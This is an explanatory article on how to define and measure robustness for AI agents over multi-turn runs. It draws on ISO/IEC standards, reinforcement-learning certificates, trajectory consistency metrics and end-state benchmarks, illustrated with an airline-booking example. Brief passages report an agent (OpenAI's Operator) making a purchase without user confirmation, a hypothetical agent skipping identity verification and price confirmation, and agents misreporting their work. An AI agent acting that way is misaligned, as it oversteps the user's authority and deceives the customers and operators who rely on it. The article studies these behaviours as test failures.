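# Defining robustness for multi-turn dialogues and AI agent trajectories

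## Robustness of a single response, and what a sequence of steps adds

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working acceptably when its conditions change. Neural networks are programs that learn numerical weights from examples and use them to turn an input into an output. Researchers usually test their robustness by altering the input slightly, such as by blurring a photograph or misspelling a word, and checking whether the output is still good enough.

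That procedure suits a program that receives one input and returns one output. Many language models now work as *agents*, which pursue a goal over several steps by calling tools, such as a search function or a booking system, and reading the results. A *run* is one execution of a task or conversation from start to finish. A definition of robustness has to specify what must remain acceptable when something disturbs a run. The three obvious candidates are each step, the final outcome, and the run as a whole. The same behaviour can count as robust under one of these definitions and not under another, but all three build on the older definition for a single response.

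### The usual definition

Take a network f, an input x, and a set N(x) of inputs that a tester regards as small variations on x. This set is the *neighbourhood* of x. In the strict version of the definition, f is robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in N(x).

A looser version replaces equality with a set A(x) of acceptable outputs:

f(x′) is in A(x) for every x′ in N(x).

The *acceptability criterion* determines which outputs belong in A(x). It is often trivial for a classifier, because only one label is right, but specifying it takes most of the effort in defining robustness for a chatbot.

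A system can satisfy either version without satisfying the other. A network that labels a photograph of a car "aeroplane" however the photograph is tilted satisfies only the strict version. A chatbot that answers a reworded question correctly but in different words satisfies only the looser one. Testers of classifiers usually start from an input that the network gets right, so that "the same" implies "correct". The ISO/IEC standard *Methodology for the use of formal methods* (2023) gives an example that starts from an image a network correctly classifies as a car and requires the same label for every rotation of it within 5 degrees.

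Using a neighbourhood also assumes that every input in it should be treated the same way. Closeness in pixels or angle is a fair guide to this for images, but closeness in wording is a poor guide for language. "Move my flight to Thursday" and "Move my flight to Tuesday" differ by a few characters and call for different actions, while a complete rewording of the request may call for the same action. Limiting how far the output may move has the same weakness, because a single "not" can make an acceptable sentence unacceptable.

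A guarantee for the car photograph is *local*, meaning it covers only that photograph and its rotations. A *global* property holds for all possible inputs and is harder to specify, particularly when the individual features of an input have no meaning on their own. This is the case for the pixels of an image, but not for the altitude reading in an aircraft's collision-avoidance system.

A claim about every point in the neighbourhood requires a proof that covers the whole neighbourhood. Testers who only sample from it can find counterexamples and estimate how common they are, but a sample without failures does not prove that there are none. In practice, most claims of robustness replace "every" with "at least a given share".

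### How ISO and IEC word it

The vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, which defines robustness as the degree to which a system can "maintain its level of functional correctness under any circumstances" (ISO/IEC, 2023). Functional correctness means correct results with the precision the task needs. The standard adds that machine-learning systems do not usually achieve this in all observed circumstances. Robustness is therefore measured against the system's own usual level of correctness. A classifier that is right on 70% of clean photographs and 69% of blurred ones is robust in this sense, even though its accuracy is low.

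ISO/IEC use "any circumstances" broadly, to include unseen, biased, invalid and adversarial inputs (the last built to mislead the system) as well as external interference. The wording looks settled, since a draft second edition, circulated in Europe as CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), keeps the definition unchanged. National bodies voted on the draft between 18 December 2025 and 12 March 2026, and ISO/IEC intend it to replace the 2023 edition.

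No test can cover "any circumstances", so the documents on measurement, the 24029 series *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, narrow the phrase. Part 1, an overview published as a technical report (ISO/IEC, 2021), uses nearly the same definition, with "performance" in place of the quality model's "functional correctness". It groups methods for assessing robustness into three families. Statistical methods measure how a score changes when conditions change, formal methods prove that a property holds over a stated range of inputs, and empirical methods rely on trials and expert judgement. A note extends the definition to hardware failure, although the report deals mainly with changes in input data. The note matters for agents because their tools can fail while the user's request stays the same.

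Part 2, the 2023 standard with the car example, covers formal methods and describes four kinds of property. *Stability* is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes, and *sensitivity* is the extent to which it varies. *Relevance* ranks the inputs by their influence on the output. *Reachability* concerns an agent acting in an environment and is the only one of the four with a time dimension.

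Part 3, which covers statistical methods, is still a draft. The December 2025 text (ISO/IEC, 2025) requires an organisation to document the domain in which it intends to use the system, and whether the test concerns unusual conditions inside that domain or conditions outside it. Where the method requires it, the organisation must also specify how it expects the system to behave under disturbance. The tester decides whether to use the strict definition, under which the output must stay unchanged, or the looser one, under which it may change within a given limit.

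Several of the draft's examples are text tests from a method called CheckList. A tester swaps neighbouring characters at random to imitate typing errors, or appends a random web address to a social-media post, and checks that the output does not change. For a program that rates the sentiment of a text, the tester adds a positive phrase and checks that confidence in a positive rating does not fall by more than a set amount. The system passes if its failure rate stays below a threshold chosen beforehand. Alternatively, a tester can compare scores under normal and abnormal conditions and set a threshold for the drop.

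ISO/IEC recorded the close of voting on part 3 (stage 40.60) on 28 April 2026 but still listed it as under development in June, so its wording may change before publication. In May 2024, ISO/IEC (2024) registered a proposal for a part 5, which would examine whether the methodology applies to other AI algorithms. Systems that answer text prompts with text come under a different series, on the testing of AI. In part 2 of that series, ISO/IEC (2025) assign them to a separate part 8.

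Except for reachability, the properties in the 24029 series treat each input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a sensor reading, as a separate item. An agent, however, receives its inputs as part of a connected sequence.

### One booking, four runs

Suppose a customer writes to an airline asking to move a booking from Tuesday to Thursday and add a checked bag. The airline's service desk uses an agent with tools to look up bookings, change flights and add baggage. Company rules require the agent to verify the customer's identity before it touches a booking, and to get the customer's agreement to the price before it charges anything. Four runs of this task might go as follows.

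| Step | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify identity | Verify identity | Read booking | Verify identity |
| 2 | Read booking | Read booking | Quote price | Read booking |
| 3 | Quote price | Quote price | Change flight to Thursday | Quote price |
| 4 | Get confirmation | Get confirmation | Add bag | Get confirmation |
| 5 | Change flight to Thursday | Add bag | | Change flight to Wednesday |
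| 6 | Add bag | Change flight to Thursday | | Change flight to Thursday |
| 7 | | | | Add bag |

All four end with the right passenger booked on the Thursday flight with one bag. They share the same *end state*, the condition of the airline's database when the run stops, but each has a different *trajectory*, the ordered record of messages, actions, tool results and changes of state.

In Run A the agent does everything as it should. In Run B it swaps the last two actions, which is harmless as long as the bag carries over to the new flight. In Run C it skips both verification and confirmation. The customer happened to own the booking and be content with the price, but the same behaviour would have let a stranger move the flight. In Run D the agent makes a clear mistake and corrects it.

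Suppose Run A is the *clean run*, with no disturbance, and the other three runs followed small rewordings of the customer's request. Whether the agent is robust to the rewordings depends on whether the requirement applies to each step, the end state, or the whole run. If each step must match Run A, Runs B, C, and D all fail. If only the end state counts, all four runs pass. A requirement on the whole run can separate Run B from Run C, but someone must then decide whether a repaired mistake, as in Run D, is tolerable.

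### What changes over many steps

At each step the agent receives a history, h, which contains the customer's messages, its own earlier actions and what the tools returned. Its next action is a = f(h). The environment then moves from state s to a new state, and the tool result is added to the history. One can still apply the single-response definition to f at any one step by varying h slightly and checking how a changes, but it is difficult to extend this to the whole run.

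In a run, later inputs depend on earlier outputs. When testing single responses, the tester chooses x′ and controls the neighbourhood N(x). In a run, the tester chooses only the disturbance, and the agent's own actions partly determine everything after it. At step 6, the history of Run A contains a receipt for a changed flight, while that of Run B contains a receipt for a bag. No definition a tester would have written in advance would count these histories as small variations on each other, and they require different actions. A guarantee around the histories of the clean run may therefore not apply to the histories that the disturbed run produces. Deviations may also grow or shrink from step to step.

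Actions also change the environment, so whether an action is correct depends on what has already happened. An agent may correctly call a tool to add one bag, then repeat the call because the result arrived late and the first attempt seemed to have failed. The customer is then charged for two bags. A tester who scores each call by its text alone would mark both as correct.

Some of these changes cannot be undone. When a classifier mislabels an image in a test, the tester records the error and moves on to the next image, but an agent that releases a seat on a full flight may find that another passenger has taken it. Run D came out well because the Thursday flight still had room when the agent turned to it, and the trajectory does not show how close the run came to failing. Unlike a single response, a run also allows *recovery*, which means reaching an acceptable outcome after a mistake. The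 definition for single responses does not cover recovery because no later output can correct the first.

Finally, an agent can often complete a task by many acceptable paths. ISO/IEC consider a stability criterion well suited to domains "where the expected answer is known to be similar", and recommend it for decisions such as classification and identification. An agent's task often has no single expected sequence of steps. If a task needs six lookups and none depends on another, the agent can make them in any of 6! = 720 equally good orders. A test that accepts only one of these orders measures conformity to an example. But the tester cannot ignore order altogether, because verifying the customer's identity is useless after the flight has been changed.

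### Reachability: the standards' own notion for agents

Part 2 of the ISO/IEC standard accounts for systems that act over time. It defines reachability as the property of whether an agent in a given environment can reach a certain set of states. The full clause appears in AZSTAND's *AZS ISO/IEC 24029-2* (2024), the Azerbaijani national edition, which is identical in content to the international standard. It says that reachability describes the behaviour of a network over several steps together with its operating environment. The set of states may be one that the agent must never enter or a target that it must reach.

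Stating such a property requires a model T of the environment, which gives the effect of the agent's action on the next state. Suppose for simplicity that the agent f observes the state s directly, so that the next state is T(s, f(s)). In a deterministic environment, the agent is safe if no run that starts in a set S₀ of starting states ever enters a set F of forbidden states. If the environment involves chance, the criterion concerns the probability of reaching F. The criterion may specify the starting states, or formal methods can determine the starting states from which it holds. The clause's example is a network that helps aircraft avoid each other, with collisions as the forbidden states. According to the clause, the advantage over stability is that this criterion can express safety properties that go beyond the relation between input and output.

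Reachability handles the airline runs better than stability does, but the result depends on how the tester defines the state. Suppose the state is the contents of the booking database, and the forbidden set contains every state in which the customer is booked on any flight other than the original Tuesday one or the requested Thursday one. Run D enters that set when the agent books Wednesday. Runs A and B never do, so the harmless swap is not counted as a failure. Run C also stays out of the set, because its bookings are acceptable at every point. To catch Run C, the tester has to think of adding a record of whether verification and confirmation have taken place, which the standard allows, and then forbid any state in which the booking has changed but the customer's identity has not been verified.

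Checking the property with formal methods requires the model T, and these methods can have trouble with scale, as ISO/IEC acknowledge in part 2. For two aircraft, the laws of motion supply much of T. For a service desk, the model would have to include what customers write, which seats other people buy in the meantime and how the tools fail. The draft of part 3 uses statistical methods instead. It describes reachability as a variation on stability or sensitivity in which the agent runs in a loop, so the test inputs form a coherent sequence instead of a set of independent items.

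The committee acknowledges that testers may miss some sequences that lead to the forbidden states, especially if the environment is unpredictable, and that the probability of the missed sequences is hard to assess. It therefore advises statistical testing of sequences only where the output space has few enough dimensions and the tester can run enough sequences to cover it. Language-model agents fall far short of these conditions. An agent choosing among ten tools at each of six steps has a million possible sequences of tool calls, even without counting the arguments to each call or the free text between calls. The series thus includes a property that suits agents, but no method that comes close to establishing it for an agent that writes free text.

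### Deciding whether a run was correct

Every definition so far requires a way to tell an acceptable output, state or run from an unacceptable one. Software testers call whatever makes that decision the *oracle*. It may be a stored answer, a program, a person or, increasingly, another language model, which is then called a *judge*. The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of finding an oracle that is both trustworthy and practical to use.

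The problem is much older than language models. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle for it exists, or if determining the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. One of her remedies was to write a second program independently from the same specification and compare the outputs. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), a survey of later research by Earl Barr, Mark Harman and colleagues, distinguished oracles that testers specify, oracles that testers derive from other material such as earlier versions of the program, and implicit oracles, which require no knowledge of the task because they detect failures, such as crashes, that are wrong in almost any program. Where none of these is available, a person has to check the output.

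The standards have the same problem. A stability criterion, in the wording of part 2, "relies on pre-existing information of the expected output". For robustness tests, *metamorphic testing*, which the draft of part 3 mentions, partly avoids this problem. The tester compares the output before and after a change and needs no correct answer for either. If a typing error changes the label, the tester can tell that something is wrong without knowing which label was right. This is why robustness has often taken less work to test than correctness.

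With agents, much of that advantage disappears. Comparison with the clean run flags Runs B, C and D alike, and the tester still has to find out which differences matter. An implicit oracle passes all four runs because nothing crashes, and a comparison of end states also passes all four. An oracle based on the airline's written rules catches Run C and passes Run B, provided that the rules are complete and the trajectory records enough to check them. Its result for Run D depends on whether the rules mention temporary errors. Choosing an oracle for a run therefore determines most of the definition of robustness.

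Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same task can differ even without a disturbance, and a failure after a disturbance may not have been caused by it. Testers therefore repeat runs and often report *pass^k*, the probability that all of k independent runs of the same task succeed. An agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs of a task has a pass^8 of about 43%, because 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

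## The view that every step should stay close to the undisturbed run

The most direct way to extend the single-response definition to a run is to apply it at every step. On this view, an agent is robust if, when disturbed, it keeps doing what it would have done in the clean run. Runs B, C and D of the airline booking all fall short to some degree, and the tester has to decide how large a departure from Run A to tolerate.

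This view makes robustness easier to test and failures easier to trace. A tester can record a clean run, take the history up to any step, reword a message or reformat a tool result in it, and ask the agent only for its next action. Each of these is an ordinary single-response test, so the existing methods of paraphrasing and inserting typing errors still apply. The tester needs neither a live booking system nor someone to play the customer. If the agent matches the clean run up to step 4 and departs from it at step 5, the tester knows which message or tool result to examine, whereas the cause of a wrong end state could be anywhere in the run.

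In some settings the procedure matters in its own right. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, start from safety-critical engineering, where the US aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically. They point out that an agent whose sequence of actions varies is harder to audit and also varies in how it fails. One of their cases is OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They argue that comparing trajectories would have flagged this.

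### Two ways to state it

One version concerns the next action, given the history. Let h₁, h₂, … be the histories in the clean run, and N(hₜ) the set of histories that the tester regards as small variations on hₜ. The agent f has *per-step stability* if

f(h′) ≈ f(hₜ) for every h′ in N(hₜ) and every step t,

where ≈ means that the two actions count as the same, for example because they call the same tool with equivalent arguments.

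Suppose that this holds without exception, that the agent and its tools are deterministic, and that the disturbance is a reworded request. The agent then takes the same first action as in the clean run, so the tool returns the same result, and the history at step 2 differs from the clean one only in the wording of the request. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the disturbed run matches the clean run throughout and is acceptable if the clean run was.

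Real agents are rarely deterministic, so a tester may first want to know how far an agent departs from itself with no disturbance at all. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, start two independent runs from an identical history h and compare their actions by meaning. The disagreement d between two actions is 0 if each implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other, and 0.5 otherwise. The score for h is the expected total over all later steps:

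U(h) = E[d(a₀, a₀′) + γ·d(a₁, a₁′) + γ²·d(a₂, a₂′) + …]

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later disagreements count for less. A score of zero means the two runs always take equivalent actions. The probability that the discounted disagreement reaches a given level δ is at most U(h)/δ. The group trained a small network to estimate U from the text of the history, so it can give a score at each turn before the run ends.

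They then used the estimate as a training signal. Training on it reduced the relative variation of a performance score between runs in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 50.5%, and final progress on the tasks improved in all eight. This is encouraging for the view that steadier agents are better agents, although the group stresses that consistency is independent of correctness.

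The other version compares whole sequences of actions. If τ is the clean trajectory, τ′ the disturbed one and D a distance between them, the requirement is D(τ, τ′) ≤ ε for some tolerance ε. A single pair of runs is a weak basis for this, because two clean runs may also differ. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, therefore compare distributions. They choose a function k that gives the similarity of two trajectories, and compute

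E[k(clean, clean′)] + E[k(disturbed, disturbed′)] − 2·E[k(clean, disturbed)].

Each E is an average over pairs of independent runs. If the disturbance makes no difference, a clean run resembles a disturbed one as much as it resembles another clean one, and the expression is zero. A statistical test shows whether the measured value is larger than chance would produce. An agent whose runs vary a lot still passes if they vary in the same way with and without the disturbance, which seems right for a definition of robustness.

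### The same choice in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward, faced this choice several years earlier. They study disturbances that make a small change δ to the numbers the agent observes, such as the pixels of a video game, without changing the true state of the game. They look for *certificates*, proofs that a property holds for every disturbance up to a given size.

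*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) gives certificates for single actions. If the agent's action stays the same, so do its immediate reward and its move to the next state. But if n states have no certificate and each has m possible actions, finding the worst total reward means running up to mⁿ trajectories (the paper prints nᵐ, apparently a slip). Ten such states with three possible actions each give 59,049 trajectories.

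Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, defined the two possible targets side by side. For a policy π, the rule by which the agent chooses an action in state s, the per-state target is the largest ε̄ such that

π(s + δ) = π(s) for every δ of size at most ε̄.

The other target is a lower bound on the total reward when an adversary may apply a disturbance of size up to ε at every step. To certify an action, they average the agent's estimate of each action's value over random noise of scale σ added to the observation. The action then provably stays the same within a radius of

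r = (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(v₁) − Φ⁻¹(v₂)],

where v₁ and v₂ are the averaged values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If v₁ is 0.8 and v₂ is 0.6, the radius is about 0.29σ. A clear favourite is hard to dislodge, and a near-tie is easy.

As long as ε is below the smallest radius along the run, no action changes, and in a deterministic environment the total reward equals that of the clean run. Once ε exceeds any of these radii, Wu and colleagues have to follow every action the agent might take into a new trajectory, compute the radii there, and keep the lowest total reward they find among the branches.

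Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the per-step requirement. They certify that expected total reward stays above a threshold for any sequence of disturbances within an overall budget, even if some actions change along the way. They argue that one failed step can make a reward guarantee built from per-step certificates worthless or impractical to compute. Their example is Pong, a video game of table tennis, where the agent's choices matter a great deal when the ball is about to reach its paddle and very little when the ball is moving away. A per-step criterion requires the same stability at both moments. An attacker who knows the game will use most of the budget when the ball is near the paddle, and their proof accounts for this. On Pong and one other task, the reward they could guarantee was higher than the reward undefended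 agents earned under a practical attack.

Later work has kept this distinction, and much of it has focused on the bound on reward. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews both kinds of certificate and extends the bound on reward to cases where an unpredictable total is itself undesirable. None of these proofs applies directly to an agent that reads text, because they measure a disturbance as a distance between lists of numbers, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two wordings of a request. The lesson for defining robustness still applies, which is that stability at every step is sufficient but not necessary for a good total, and is a fragile way to establish one.

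### Measuring how far two runs differ

Language-model researchers have mostly measured closeness instead of proving it. Rabanser and colleagues use two scores, both computed over repeated runs of the same task. One ignores order. For each run, they calculate what share of the actions belongs to each type, such as lookups or updates, and compare these shares between runs by *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

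JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p·log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q·log₂(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2.

With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 when two runs use the action types in identical proportions and 1 when they have no type in common. The other score takes order into account, using the *Levenshtein distance*, or edit distance, divided by the length of the longer sequence. This distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. For both scores, the researchers average over all pairs of runs and subtract the result from 1, so that higher means more consistent.

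They ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks: τ-bench, in which an agent handles simulated customer-service requests, and GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and work with files. Agents scored substantially higher on action types than on order, a pattern the researchers call "what but not when". *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page on the group's public Holistic Agent Leaderboard, lists 0.883 for action types and 0.815 for order. The leaderboard lists 0.857 and 0.754 for the older GPT-5.2 on the same airline tasks. The gap is wider on open-ended work. In the leaderboard's *Consistency on GAIA*, which covers 12 agents, scores range from 0.66 to 0.83 for action types and from 0.49 to 0.73 for order.

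The researchers attribute the gap to agents choosing similar actions in a different order. That probably explains part of it, but the two scores are not on a common scale, and some of the gap would appear without any reordering. For example, Run D contains every action of Run A in the same order, plus one extra, yet it scores 0.99 on action types and only 0.86 on order.

These figures come from repeated runs under identical conditions, so they measure consistency. To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues compare success rates with and without a disturbance. Raj and colleagues applied both distances to disturbed runs. In one experiment, they moved the problem descriptions for a set of programming tasks out of the agent's instructions and into a simulated issue tracker, which the agent had to query. The agent OpenHands, running the model Kimi K2, scored 0.931 for action types and 0.549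 for order, and solved only about a quarter of the tasks. The trajectory scores help show what changed, but it is hard to treat the low order score as a fault in the agent, because reading the tracker takes steps that the clean run did not need. An agent that copied the clean run exactly would never have found the problem description.

The best evidence that similar steps go with good results comes from *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026). Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and measured the similarity of tool sequences by normalised edit distance. Where a model's tool sequences on a task were most alike, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where they varied more. Differences in the arguments that the models passed to the tools were not significantly related to success, since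 many were trivial, such as "Alice" instead of "alice".

The result is weaker than it looks, partly because Yagubyan counted a run as correct only if it called all the necessary tools. A missing call therefore lowers both the similarity and the correctness score, which creates some of the link between them. He also found that 60% of first departures came in the first two steps, and suggests that monitoring those steps would catch most of the variation. But his tasks took only about two to three tool calls on average, which left little room for later departures. On GAIA, agents with a more consistent order even seem to be less accurate. The three agents on the leaderboard with the most consistent order answer between 20% and 35% of the questions correctly, while the most accurate agent, at 74.7%, has the least consistent order. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a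 task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

### The four bookings scored

The airline runs show which kinds of runs score well under such measures. Turning Run A into Run B takes two edits, one to remove "add bag" from the end and one to insert it before the flight change. Run C also takes two, to delete the identity check and the confirmation. Run D takes one, to insert the mistaken booking for Wednesday. The last column averages the two consistency scores, as Rabanser and colleagues do.

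| Run compared with A | Edit distance | Divergence of action types | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: harmless swap | 2/6 ≈ 0.33 | 0 | 0.83 |
| C: both checks skipped | 2/6 ≈ 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| D: wrong day, then corrected | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.92 |

The harmless swap and the skipped checks are equally far from the clean run in edit distance, and the only run in which the agent booked the wrong flight is the closest. Changing the tolerance doesn't help, because any threshold that accepts B also accepts C.

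Action types separate B from C, and the average keeps some of that difference. But another run could take the same actions as Run A but verify the customer's identity only at the very end. Its proportions of action types would match Run A's, and its edit distance would again be 2/6. This run would therefore get the same score as the harmless swap on both measures and on their average, even though the identity check would come too late to protect anyone.

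Distance is even less reliable as a measure when it leaves out the arguments. If the agent had booked Wednesday and stopped there, its sequence of tool names would be identical to Run A's and its distance would be zero. Yagubyan's finding that arguments rarely matter is therefore a poor guide for a booking system, where the date is an argument. Counting only tool calls can also miss errors. An agent usually gets a customer's confirmation in conversation, so a record of its tool calls would not show that it had failed to ask.

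### Comparing steps by meaning or importance

A defender of the view can reply that this is an argument against crude distance measures. A tester can give edits different weights and compare actions by more than their names. Abichandani and colleagues already treat two differently worded actions as the same if they are equivalent. Raj and colleagues found calls to the same tool that differed only in an optional parameter, and they ask for measures that take the contents of a call into account.

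Comparing steps by meaning handles differences in wording and equivalent arguments, but not differences in order. "Change the flight" and "add a bag" do not mean the same thing, so Run B still differs from Run A at two steps. The tester has to know that neither action affects the other in this airline's system to see that the swap is harmless.

The other remedy is to weight edits by when they occur. Raj and colleagues weight edits near the end of a run more heavily, reasoning that early variation is often just exploration while late variation suggests that the agent is still unsure. This works well as a diagnostic. On a set of database tasks with reordered column headers, it showed that the departures of one agent, Codex with GPT-5-mini, fell mostly in the first part of the run, while those of OpenHands continued much later and pointed to trouble in assembling the result. It would give the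 wrong ranking as a standard of acceptability for the bookings. The swap in Run B comes at the end and the missing identity check in Run C belongs at the start, so B would count as further from A than C.

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) weigh steps by whether they change the environment. On τ-bench, they found that each further deviation in a state-changing action cut the odds of success by up to 92% for airline tasks and 96% for retail tasks. This is strong evidence that steps differ in importance. But verifying an identity and asking for confirmation don't change the booking database. If only state-changing actions counted, Runs A and C would be identical, since in both the agent changes the flight to Thursday and then adds the bag.

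A tester could set the weights by hand, with a heavy penalty for a missing identity check and none for a harmless swap. This would mean writing rules for which steps must happen and in what order. Those rules would determine what is acceptable, and closeness to Run A would add little.

Rabanser and colleagues concede that stable trajectories are not always desirable. They say practitioners may leave trajectory consistency out of the overall score for open-ended creative work, and they suggest treating it as a diagnostic where flexibility has value. They also note that an agent that explores several solution paths may cope better with unexpected obstacles than one that sticks to a fixed plan. If a tool fails and only a different route will finish the task, the agent that ranks highest on the per-step criterion could get stuck.

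### Histories the agent creates itself

An agent's own actions shape the histories it reads later, and a better distance measure cannot fix this problem. The argument that stability at each step makes the whole run stable works only if every action matches the one in the undisturbed run. A result such as "stable on 95% of the histories from a clean run" does not show what the agent does after the other 5%, or whether its departure from the clean run then grows or fades.

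Some research already works around this. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), which uses trajectory distances to estimate how far to trust an agent's answer, scores the first action separately because all runs are certain to share the same prompt at that point. Abichandani and colleagues let the two runs continue separately after they split and keep comparing them at the same depth. This measures how far the runs drift apart, but the actions compared now respond to different situations, so a difference between them need not be a fault in either.

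The tester could instead collect histories from disturbed runs and test the agent on those, but the clean run then has no matching step for comparison. Once the agent in Run D has booked Wednesday, it should change the flight again. Run A has no such step because the agent never made that mistake there.

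## The view that only the outcome must hold

On this view, an agent is robust if disturbances do not keep it from an acceptable outcome, whatever it does on the way. When the agent in Run D books Wednesday by mistake, the tester waits for the run to stop, then checks whether the customer has a seat on Thursday's flight and one checked bag. The tester does not need to compare the mistaken booking with a matching step in the clean run.

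The case for this view starts with what customers want. Someone who asks an airline to move a flight to Thursday wants the seat and doesn't care whether the agent adds the bag before or after changing the flight. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends judging agents in the same way. The company's engineers found that tests requiring particular tool calls in a particular order were too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. They advise that it is often better to grade "what the agent produced, not the path it took".

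Outcomes are also easier to check. Two conversations about the same booking may not share a single sentence, so a person or a judge must decide whether they are equivalent. A program can compare the flight number in the airline's database with the correct one. Checking the database also guards against an agent's mistaken account of its own work. An agent may tell the customer that it has booked the flight, but Anthropic defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the database.

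To state the view exactly, let v be a *verifier*, a program that takes the starting state S₀ and the end state S_f and returns 1 if the agent has completed the task and 0 otherwise. The agent is robust on the task if

v(S_f′, S₀) = 1 for every disturbance in the tester's chosen set,

where S_f′ is the end state of the disturbed run. The clean run does not appear in this definition. The same check therefore works however far the disturbed history has moved from the clean one, which is where the per-step view broke down. For agents that act partly at random, a required probability of success replaces the 1.

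### Checking the database at the end

This way of testing conversational agents goes back to *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Many earlier tests used conversations collected in advance. Yao, Shinn and colleagues instead had a language model play the customer, so the conversation could take a different course each time, and compared the final database with a correct one prepared beforehand. They pointed out that a customer may phrase the same request in different ways that all lead to the same end state.

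In one of their tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If only one of these is possible, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The score is

r = r_action × r_output,

where both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the final database is identical to the correct one, in which the return of the bottle is the sole change. The second is 1 only if the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent may look up anything it likes, in any order, because lookups leave the database as it was.

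An exact comparison is fair only if the task has a single right end state. If the simulated customer's instructions left out the payment method, for example, the customer might choose a different one each time, and correct runs would end in different databases. Yao and colleagues rewrote the instructions after trial runs until they saw no ambiguity left. They then ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined the tasks that the agent rarely or never solved. Because each task must have a single right end state, τ-bench leaves out requests with several good answers, such as "find me something cheap next week".

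Even so, a single target end state can be too narrow. Anthropic report that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy in one task of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Its solution was better for the customer than the expected one, but the test marked it as a failure. Someone who holds the outcome view can replace the single target with a set of acceptable end states, just as the looser definition for single responses replaces one right output with a set.

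End-state checks have remained popular. The survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes task completion as the predominant measure of agent performance. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) adopts τ-bench's check, which it calls "final-state evaluation", but acknowledges that the check overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction. In *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), the agent writes the code for an on-screen form, and the customer gives the task details through that form instead of in conversation. The criterion is still an exact match of the final database.

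### ReliabilityBench

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) defines robustness using the end-state check. A task has four parts: a description d, an initial state S₀, a set of tools T and a verifier v. In one example, the description is an instruction to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris on a certain day for Bob. The initial state contains two flights, priced at 500 and 300. The tools let the agent search for flights, hold one and confirm the booking. The verifier checks that the cheaper flight has a confirmed reservation in Bob's name.

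Gupta then rewords the description and states what should stay the same. This is an adaptation of metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) gives the simplest metamorphic rule for language models, which is that a paraphrased input should leave the output the same. Gupta's *action metamorphic relation* applies the rule to the end state instead of the text. For most rewordings it is

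v(S_f, S₀) = v(S_f′, S₀).

The agent may call different tools after the rewording and write a different reply, as long as the verifier gives the same result. Taken literally, the equation also holds for an agent that fails both versions, like the network that labels a car "aeroplane" at every angle. Gupta avoids this problem in the experiments by reporting success rates. The relation lets a tester write one verifier for the original task and use it for every rewording.

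Real customers reword their requests, tools fail, and agents differ from run to run, often all at once. Gupta combines the three in a *reliability surface*:

R(k, ε, λ) = the average over tasks of pass^k, with rewording of strength ε and tool faults of intensity λ.

R(1, 0, 0) is the ordinary success rate, and a larger k requires that more runs of each task succeed. The strength ε labels the kinds of rewording the tester applies. In the experiments, 0.1 means synonyms, different date formats and reordered details, and 0.2 adds irrelevant information, corrections and full paraphrases, so 0.2 is not necessarily twice as severe as 0.1. At λ = 0.2, faults affect about 17.5% of tool calls. Some calls time out or hit a rate limit, and others return incomplete, outdated or differently formatted data.

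The experiments used 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each in two agent designs, ReAct and Reflexion. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a stage in which the model reflects on its failures. Each model attempted every task twice in each design, at each of three strengths of rewording and two levels of faults, for 480 runs per model. Another 320 runs tested types of fault separately, bringing the total to 1,280. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at a rewording strength of ε = 0.2, where GPT-4o scored 88.8%.

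Each percentage for Gemini is based on 160 runs, so successes fell from 155 to 141. Half of the runs behind each percentage had tool faults, so even the 96.9% was not measured under clean conditions. If all the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the fall would run from about 3 to 14 percentage points. But each task supplies eight of the 160 runs, and the agents may fail the same awkwardly worded task every time, so two such tasks could account for all 14 lost successes.

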